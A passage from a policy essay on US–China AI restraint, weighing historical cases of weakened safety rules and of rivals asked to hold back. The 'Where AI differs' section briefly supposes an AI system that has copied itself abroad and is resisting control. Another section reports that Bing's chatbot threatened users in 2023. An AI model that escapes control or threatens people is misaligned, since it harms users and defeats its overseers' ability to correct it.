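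Chips would be a much harder problem. The Chinese government could quickly take computing power away from hospitals and online shops, but making up for years of falling behind in chip production would take longer. China could therefore suddenly start racing to superintelligence, but it probably wouldn't catch up with the United States within a few months unless it also stole American models.

Some Americans believe China would exploit any American restraint. Republican representative Kat Cammack wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy" to see Washington scare Americans into slowing down. If the risk from AI is low or medium, this concern is a good reason not to slow down alone, but it isn't evidence of whether China would keep an agreement that limited both countries.

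The evidence that China would cheat comes partly from its companies' behaviour. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing restricted chips to China. The case suggests that some people will evade controls when the rewards are high enough, but the rules they allegedly broke were American, and China never agreed to them. If China signed a treaty, its government might enforce it, particularly if it believed the United States was complying. It might also let companies cheat and deny knowing about it, so any agreement would need verification.

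### Would a bigger lead help?

Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead before negotiating. In its first scenario for 2028, America has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and its models are one to two years ahead of China's. The lead gives democracies time to write rules for AI and China a reason to cooperate. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them more widely in its economy and army.

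A large lead would make it safer for America to slow down, but it's less clear that China would then want to slow down too. In the models of AI races discussed earlier, a country far behind may give up the contest or take greater risks to catch up, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how much it can gain by cutting corners. Chan also shares the worry that export controls may strengthen Chinese chipmaking in the long term.

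The Shenzhen summit provides some evidence for both views. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip restrictions. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An economist quoted in the article thought China was trying to stop further controls, so pressure may have helped keep China negotiating. The pressure didn't produce a limit on AI development, and the United States wasn't asking for one.

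### Evidence that would settle it

Public speeches won't show whether China is racing, because its leaders would talk about adoption and human control in either case. The use of scarce resources would be more revealing:

| What to look at | If China mainly wants adoption | If China is racing to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The best chips | Most of them serve customers | A few huge training projects take a growing share |
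| The best models | Companies sell or publish them | Companies keep them in-house to speed up AI research |
| The government's role | It subsidises many companies and users | It combines companies' chips and researchers in one project |

The public evidence mostly fits the middle column. Chinese developers have published so many strong models that their downloads have overtaken those of American models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Anthropic says that some Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would fit the last column. But they might also be doing this to charge customers for access, as American companies do.

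Whether China would keep a promise is a separate question, and small agreements could help answer it. Each government will eventually have to choose between reporting an embarrassing accident through the incident channel and hiding it. If Chinese officials promptly report a serious failure at a Chinese company, and American intelligence confirms the report, Americans will have more reason to trust them with a larger agreement. Chinese officials can judge the United States in the same way.

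## What happened when industries weakened earlier safety rules?

In the four cases below, American companies or their allies blocked or weakened safety rules on petrol, finance, aircraft and medicines. The government tightened the rules in every case, but only after people had suffered serious harm. In two of the cases, supporters of looser rules warned that business would go to foreign competitors, much as AI companies now warn about China.

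### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which made more powerful engines possible. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. According to *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded petrol, American doctors diagnosed lead poisoning in children in 1887, and France, Belgium and Austria banned white-lead paint indoors in 1909.

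The danger to factory workers was obvious. In October 1924, men making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and several died. Eleven more workers died at GM and DuPont plants around the same time, according to Environmental Health News. A Standard Oil spokesman told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the company that sold it suspended sales.

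That month, the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether the fuel endangered the public. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, as the first speaker after the government officials. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'gift of God'?* (1985) explains that much of the controversy was about whether the industry had to prove that leaded petrol was safe or health experts had to prove that it was dangerous.

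The Surgeon General asked seven experts to study leaded gasoline, and they reported in under eight months. Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, found no good grounds at the time for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel. They also warned that wider use over many years might cause slower and less obvious illness, and wanted the government to keep studying the risk.

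Sales resumed, the bans ended, and the government did little of the research. For about four decades, a laboratory funded by the lead industry did most of it. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. He said the industry would give up leaded petrol if anyone proved it harmful, but few people outside the industry had the money or data to try.

In *Ethyl lead gas history*, the historian William Kovarik writes that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead in gasoline, although ethanol was one and GM's researchers had tested it. He found that 50 years passed before scientific, court or regulatory challenges had any influence.

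The Environmental Protection Agency set its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. By the 1970s, the car industry's interests had changed because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits, and GM had sold its share of the additive business in 1962.

Lead can damage a child's brain without making the child look ill, so parents could not notice the harm. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average blood lead level of young American children fell by roughly three-quarters, largely because of unleaded petrol.

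### Financial derivatives

Swaps are a common type of derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In 1993, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, exempted swaps whose terms the two parties negotiated individually. Public Citizen recounts that swaps then became increasingly standardised, which left it unclear whether many were legal.

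In May 1998, Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper in which she asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation but proposed no specific rule. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected the same day, saying that even raising the question could cast doubt on existing contracts.

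That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, and the Federal Reserve had to arrange a rescue by other financial firms. A month later, Congress barred the CFTC for six months from acting on Born's questions.

After Born left, the heads of the four agencies jointly advised Congress to exempt most private derivatives, warning that continued legal uncertainty could drive the business abroad. Congress followed their advice in December 2000 with a law that largely prohibited federal regulators from overseeing derivatives traded between large institutions. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003) describes the law as the most significant change to American futures law in 25 years.

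Banks had lobbied for the exemption, but the officials who recommended it also believed that large financial firms could judge their own risks better than a regulator could. Alan Greenspan, a former Federal Reserve chairman, told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in this belief.

By then the insurance company AIG had nearly failed. It had sold credit default swaps, which are promises to pay if a borrower defaults, on tens of billions of dollars' worth of mortgage-related securities. An ordinary insurer has to set money aside for future claims, but AIG didn't have to for these contracts. When house prices fell, it couldn't provide the collateral it owed, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

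Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that private derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis, and it called the 2000 law a key turning point. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC in 2010, had told the commission that the crisis had many causes but that derivatives "played a central role". Gensler had supported the 2000 law as a Treasury official, which makes his statement more credible, although his agency also stood to gain power from new rules.

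Only six of the ten commissioners, all appointed by Democrats, endorsed the report. One of them was Born, who was in effect judging a decision that had gone against her. Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes of the crisis, including a worldwide credit bubble. They pointed out that European countries with different rules had also suffered, and they thought derivatives unrelated to credit had played no meaningful part. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy and argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps.

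The dissenters' arguments make it hard to blame the whole crisis on the 2000 law. The law is much easier to blame for AIG's troubles, because a regulator with power over the company's swaps could have made it hold more collateral. But AIG already had a federal supervisor, which failed to deal with the danger.

In July 2010, less than two years after AIG's rescue, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The law requires many derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. It exempts businesses such as airlines that use derivatives to protect themselves against changing prices. Companies must still report exempt trades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012), so regulators can now see a market that was largely hidden from them in 2008.

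### The Boeing 737 MAX

US aviation authorities have relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. In 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting manufacturers run whole units of employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The FAA says this frees its own staff for new or safety-critical technology. The FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

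In 2012, Congress told the FAA to consider delegating more of its certification work. Company employees were already doing more than 90% of it. A former head of the National Transportation Safety Board told Claims Journal (2019) that manufacturers, including Boeing, had complained that slow approvals put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. The FAA had warned lawmakers that reducing its authority could have consequences, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

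Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new, more efficient A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

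The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what people inside Boeing knew:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact".
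- In 2015, an employee who did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.
- In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the change.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA and responded said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four employees who represented the FAA knew about the 10-second test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing wasn't legally required to share the result.

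The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS both times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. The FAA said that the MAX had gone through the standard process and that the agency had never let companies certify themselves. The committee answered that the rules were flawed if a plane that complied with them could crash twice in five months.

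The FAA could have kept any part of the MAX's certification for itself, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, so delegation didn't force it to miss the problem. A law passed in October 2018 loosened the system further, but too late to affect the plane's approval. According to International Business Times, Boeing and its allies had lobbied for that law by arguing that the FAA's slowness threatened Boeing's ability to compete with Airbus.

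In December 2020, Congress repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to streamline certification. It kept the system of delegation, in which manufacturers' employees represent the FAA, but prohibited manufacturers from pressuring those employees. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical design information and authorised $27 million a year for the FAA to hire experts. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It fully returned this power on 20 July 2026, after FAA inspectors and Boeing had taken turns issuing certificates and found comparable production quality (FAA, 2026).

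The looser rules were supposed to help Boeing compete with Airbus. In 2019, with the MAX grounded, Boeing delivered 380 airliners and Airbus delivered 863.

### The 1962 drug law

In 1961, Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to make drug companies prove that their products worked and to lower the price of medicines. At the time, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. Kefauver also wanted to make companies license important new drugs to competitors after three years, and to deny patents for minor variations on existing drugs unless they worked significantly better.

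The bill didn't have enough support in the Senate, and a committee weakened it in 1962. That July, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly refused to approve it in the United States. But the drug's American distributor had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets, which they passed on to about 20,000 patients in loosely controlled trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant.

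Congress passed a revised bill by October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. But Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* explains. Congress didn't restore the compulsory licences, and waited until 1984 to make cheap copies of drugs with expired patents much easier to sell.

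Thalidomide had little to do with the bill's central reform, the requirement that drugs be shown to be effective. The drug worked as a sedative, so that requirement would not have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had blocked it using powers the FDA already had. The scandal helped the provisions that seemed to be about safety but did little for those about prices.

Some critics think the law was a mistake. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that made drug development inefficient. It points out that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, so the animal tests that regulators came to rely on could have missed the danger. The requirement to prove effectiveness is easier to defend, because the FDA applied it to drugs already on sale and found that more than 1,000 products didn't work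 as their makers claimed.

### How the cases compare

| | Leaded petrol | Derivatives | 737 MAX | Drug law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How visible was the harm? | Obvious in workers, hidden in children | Hidden until firms began to fail | Obvious after the crashes | Obvious in newborn babies |
| Who held the evidence? | Mainly the industry | The trading firms | Boeing | Drug companies, doctors and the FDA |
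| Was there a substitute? | Yes, including ethanol | Yes, cleared and reported contracts | Yes, a safer design or other aircraft | Yes, other sedatives |
| Did anyone invoke foreign rivals? | Not prominently | Yes, foreign financial centres | Yes, Airbus | Not prominently |
| How long did correction take? | 47 years from the 1926 report to the first federal limits | 12 years from Born's paper | 26 months from the first crash | About three months from the press reports |

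How visible the harm was seems to have mattered most. The deaths of refinery workers stopped sales of leaded petrol within months, while the harm to children continued for decades. The cause of the deaths also has to be clear. After the first MAX crash, Boeing could suggest that the pilots had made mistakes, but this was much harder to believe after the second.

Having a substitute didn't guarantee quick action. Ethanol was available in the 1920s, but the lead industry had no reason to promote it. Substitutes helped more once powerful companies wanted them, as when carmakers wanted unleaded petrol in the 1970s. Substitutes also made it easier for countries to agree to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

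In industries that sold in an international market, people warned about losing business to foreign rivals. The warnings were plausible, since a bank can move a trading desk to London and an airline can buy from Airbus, but the people making them paid too little attention to the harm a failure would do at home. AIG sold many of its swaps through a London office, and American taxpayers still had to rescue it.

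### Asking for proof first

The 1926 committee was right that nobody had proved leaded petrol harmful to the public, but it was a mistake to let sales expand while the industry controlled most of the research that could have proved the harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that demands for proof can delay AI regulation in the same way. It describes a "deny and delay playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded research that cast doubt on the danger, then argued that the science was too uncertain to act on. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

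In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it shouldn't act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." The paper compares this statement with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 and wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced AI models would cause mass casualties. The two arguments are similar, but that doesn't show that the letter was wrong. People who oppose a rule for good reasons also ask for evidence, and the paper warns against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp.

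A better test is whether someone who asks for evidence also supports rules that would produce it. The paper distinguishes rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to assess risks and report accidents. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second, because without such rules the uncertainty may never go away.

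Companies have little incentive to collect this evidence voluntarily. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help someone sue them. If the law required companies to record test results, a cautious company would at least not be at a disadvantage in court for having looked for problems.

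The paper lists 15 rules that would produce evidence, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, the United States had only one of them fully in place, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several. By this standard, SB 53 is a sensible first step.

Opponents worry that such rules will lead to stricter ones. The paper argues that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer if legislators act on the evidence, but the lead industry's experience suggests that a government may instead keep asking for more research because research is easier than a decision.

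### Cases chosen for their disasters

Historians write about leaded petrol and the 737 MAX because they ended badly. Far fewer people write about cases where an industry weakened a rule and nobody was hurt. Suppose three disasters followed weakened rules over a century. The disaster rate would be 1% if industries had weakened 300 rules in that time, but 50% if they had weakened only six. Nobody has counted how many rules industries have weakened, so we can't use these cases to estimate how dangerous it is to weaken a typical rule.

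Aviation also provides some evidence that delegating certification work to manufacturers wasn't reckless in every respect. Defenders of delegation told Claims Journal that no passenger had died in an accident on a US commercial airline between 2009 and 2018, while manufacturers' employees were doing most of the certification work.

But a good safety record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the National Transportation Safety Board, said that delegation "works great until it doesn't", though he also thought the FAA couldn't do without it.

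The choice of cases can also make the danger look too small, because historians can study only the harms that somebody eventually discovered. If Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was trying to measure the age of the Earth, hadn't noticed how much lead had contaminated his samples, leaded petrol might have stayed off the list of known harms for much longer.

The four cases are therefore better evidence of how weakened rules cause harm than of how often they do. For most products, a 1% chance of disaster might be acceptable if it allowed faster innovation, but it would be far too high if the disaster could kill most of humanity.

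### Where AI differs

Governments corrected all four mistakes after the harm had happened. The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX in a day, and the Treasury could pay for AIG's rescue. Nobody could recall an engineered disease or an AI system that had copied itself abroad and was resisting control.

AI also changes faster, so a reform that took 26 months, as one did after the first MAX crash, could easily come too late. But a regulator with the legal power could restrict a model running on a company's own computers much faster than the country could replace its cars or petrol pumps.

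In some respects, outsiders can examine AI more easily than they could examine lead or Boeing's software. Anyone can test a released model, whereas few scientists in 1926 could measure small amounts of lead in children, and no airline pilot could have tested software that the manual didn't mention. This advantage disappears when a developer uses its best models only in-house, because the developer then controls the evidence, much as Boeing did.

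The heads of several leading AI companies have also said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The lead industry never made such an admission about leaded gasoline. These statements should make it harder for the AI companies to deny the danger later, though they can still dispute whether a particular rule would reduce it.

The science of AI risk is less settled than the science of lead was. In 1925, everyone agreed that lead was poisonous and argued about how much was harmful. Experts today still disagree about whether AI could escape human control. This uncertainty makes some demands for evidence more reasonable than they were for lead. It also makes it more important that somebody other than the developers can collect that evidence.

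Foreign competition is also harder to manage in AI than in aviation. Boeing's main rival, Airbus, had to satisfy a European regulator with standards similar to those in the United States, and the American and European regulators generally accepted each other's certificates. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for frontier AI.

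## What happened when earlier rivals were asked to hold back?

Foreign competition mattered much more in the next five cases, which run from 1949 to 2001, than in those above, where it was one argument among several. Each time, the United States had to decide whether to limit a technology or an industry when other countries might not. It refused to limit hydrogen bombs and greenhouse gases. It held back on biological weapons, supersonic airliners and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though its rivals didn't always do the same.

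### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump" in response. He wanted a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, though nobody yet knew how to make one work. An atomic bomb inside it would set off a far more powerful fusion reaction.

The commission's scientific advisers met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and expected it to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. None of the eight members present supported an all-out programme.

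Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise never to build the bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought that it might become "a weapon of genocide", that building it wouldn't deter the Russians from doing the same, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet attack about as well with atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed a conditional promise instead. The United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and if a country broke the pledge, instruments outside its borders would probably detect the test.

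Such a pledge would have been unusually easy to check. The committee believed that only a real explosion could show whether a design worked, so a country that cheated would have had to rely on an untested weapon or set off a blast that others could detect. The Americans had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) disagreed. In a November memorandum, they wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that if the United States alone held back, that would not stop others. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) urged the president to proceed "at highest priority". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief in favour. The scientists who opposed the bomb respected the secrecy rules and lobbied very little.

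McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. By 19 January 1950, Truman had told his staff that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". On 31 January, he met the three officials he had appointed to advise him and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they nodded, he said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and according to Oxford University Press, Truman had made up his mind before it began.

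Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had confessed four days earlier to spying for the Soviet Union. Bundy thinks the confession came too late to affect the January decision. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), in an article first published in 1990, argues that it definitely influenced Truman's second order six weeks later. That order turned continued research into an all-out programme.

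### Was there a chance to stop?

Bundy believed that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. But he complained that nobody gave the president a third option, which was to offer the Soviet Union a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet territory, and both sides could have continued theoretical research. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, or that Truman's advisers studied it.

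The Joint Chiefs' argument was about the United States holding back unilaterally, so it didn't address this proposal. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), Truman publicly promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. But the existing American plan, from 1946, required intrusive inspections that the Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected.

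Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American decision to stop as a trick or as stupidity, and would have pressed on in either case. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) reports that he also dismissed the idea of an agreement. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of his memoirs by his friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev, found that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's leading American advocate, than to Oppenheimer. The historian David Holloway, who used declassified Soviet documents, also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated, according to Amok Dispatch's summary of his book.

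The Soviet government's actions fit Sakharov's account. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the government put a group that included him to work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, well before Truman made his decision. Sakharov was only 28 in January 1950 and took no part in Stalin's political decisions, so he couldn't know how Stalin would have answered a formal offer. Bundy argued that the United States should have asked, not that Stalin would have accepted, so Sakharov's evidence counts against Bundy's argument only if asking would have done harm.

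The physicist Herbert York, who had run an American weapons laboratory, estimated how far the United States would have fallen behind if it had delayed developing the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision to develop one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the United States had started only after the August 1953 test and taken another 33 months, it would have tested its bomb in the spring of 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. York expected it to be quicker, because basic research would have continued during the delay. The United States also had about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, compared with the Soviet Union's 200.

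American restraint might have slowed the Soviet programme too. *The Race Accelerates*, a history by Goncharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, describes how a huge American explosion in March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed. They worked out the crucial idea within about two months. Without that test, they might have spent longer on designs that could never have worked.

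York's calculation is a strong argument against the claim that the United States had no time to negotiate, but it doesn't remove the political risk of holding back. Bundy thought a president who had unilaterally renounced the bomb, and then learned of a Soviet test, would have suffered terrible damage at home. He would have been much safer if he had offered Stalin a test ban and been rejected.

### Greenhouse gases

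In 1997, governments were preparing to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which would set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The plan exempted developing countries from new limits, partly because rich countries had caused most past emissions. In July, the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

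The resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), names China first among the exempt countries. It opposes any agreement that would limit American emissions without setting limits for developing countries over the same period, and also any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Opponents of the treaty stressed both points. That year, an industry-funded advertising campaign attacked it with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The Congressional Record (1997) of the debate also includes an article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp called "A Treaty Built on Hot Air".

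Byrd (1998) reminded his colleagues in *Global Climate Change* that American negotiators knew what the Senate wanted and that several senators were in the delegation in Kyoto. The negotiators still agreed to a treaty that set no limits on China's emissions. President Clinton's administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators, saying that it exempted 80% of the world, "including major population centers such as China and India", and would harm the economy.

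The senators were right to expect emissions from developing countries to grow quickly, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. But rejecting the treaty did nothing to slow the growth of China's emissions. The vote also doesn't show whether the exemption was the senators' main objection or a convenient one, because a senator who cared only about coal miners' jobs could have voted for the same resolution.

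Later events suggest that the cost mattered a great deal. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country, including China, sets its own target, yet the United States has left the agreement twice. In 2017 President Trump complained that it let China's emissions keep rising for years, so the argument about China changed but continued after China joined.

### Biological weapons

The United States had made biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced them and limited American research to defence, without waiting for Soviet agreement. The army then destroyed its stocks.

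Nixon could do this because the weapons added little to American security. They were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Developing them further might even have made the country less safe by showing poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The secretary of defence and many scientists supported the change. The public had also become suspicious of such research, especially after a nerve gas test in Utah in 1968 apparently killed thousands of sheep.

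The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons, but it had no verification system. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that officially did civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's real size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992.

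Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. This is close to the reaction Sakharov predicted for the hydrogen bomb, and it shows how little a promise can achieve when neither side can check the other.

The United States still lost very little by keeping its word. The Soviet Union never used its advantage in a war, and matching it would have given Nixon's successors a weapon they didn't need. But Nixon's decision didn't protect people from Soviet weapons, and the people of Sverdlovsk suffered from an accident that Soviet compliance would have prevented.

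### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the government would help build an American supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan Am, then the leading American international airline, had just reserved several. The Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144, which first flew in December 1968. Concorde followed two months later. The American design, by Boeing, was bigger and faster than either, but it never got beyond a mock-up.

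Supporters of the American supersonic airliner warned that without it the country would lose its lead in aviation, along with exports and tens of thousands of jobs. Opponents disliked the sonic booms, doubted that airlines could make money from the plane, and objected to the government paying most of the development cost. Some scientists feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971, both houses of Congress voted to end the funding against President Nixon's wishes, the Senate by 51–46.

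As everyone expected, the Europeans and the Soviets kept developing supersonic airliners after the United States stopped funding Boeing's. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and the two governments never recovered what they had spent. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing laid off thousands of workers when the funding ended, but it sold far more ordinary jets, including the 747, than its rivals sold supersonic ones.

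With hindsight, losing this race was an advantage. Congress couldn't be sure of that in 1971, when supporters still expected to sell hundreds of planes. But sceptics already had good arguments, and the possible loss was limited. If Concorde had succeeded, Boeing would have lost sales, but the United States wouldn't have lost a war and could have restarted its own programme later.

### The ozone layer

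In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, called this unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed they were harmful. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Other uses kept growing, and by the early 1980s DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes because it saw little demand for them.

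DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986, the company said it would support international limits, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, its chief executive told senators that the science didn't justify a drastic cut. Less than three weeks later, after a new scientific assessment, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

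Foreign competition was one of the reasons DuPont wanted a treaty. American companies had already stopped using CFCs in most spray cans, while European producers had not, and the American companies feared that another American law would restrict only them. CFCs also made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company had a good chance of leading the market for replacements.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required its members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It gave developing countries ten more years, during which they could increase their use up to a limit. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stop selling to them, so a country couldn't stay out and take over the business. In 1990, members agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991, and India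 in 1992.

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0. The treaty is the most revealing comparison with Kyoto because it also gave developing countries easier terms, and China hadn't even joined yet. But the easier terms were temporary, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the main American producer supported it. Cutting CFCs was also cheap. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more from preventing skin cancer than it would spend, even if it acted alone.

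Members did sometimes cheat. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Neither the measurements nor the response depended on trusting China's own reports.

### What went with restraint

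| | Hydrogen bomb | Kyoto Protocol | Biological weapons | Supersonic airliners | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the US hold back? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did its rivals? | No | Many rich countries did; China had no limits | The Soviet Union did not | No | Yes, with some cheating |
| Gain expected from winning | Very large | Moderate: cheaper energy and a trade advantage | Small for a nuclear power | Large to supporters, doubtful to critics | Small once substitutes were likely |
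| Could outsiders see cheating? | Yes, when a country tested a bomb | Mostly, from fuel use | No | Rivals carried on openly | Yes, from the air and from trade |
| Was there a substitute? | Partly: atomic bombs | Not a cheap one | Yes: nuclear weapons | Yes: ordinary airliners | Yes, within several years |
| Support at home for restraint | Weak, in a secret debate | Very weak in the Senate | Strong | A narrow majority in Congress | Strong, including industry by 1988 |
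| Cost of holding back alone | Probably small militarily, large politically | Disputed, possibly large | Small | Lost jobs and possible lost exports | Small compared with the benefits |

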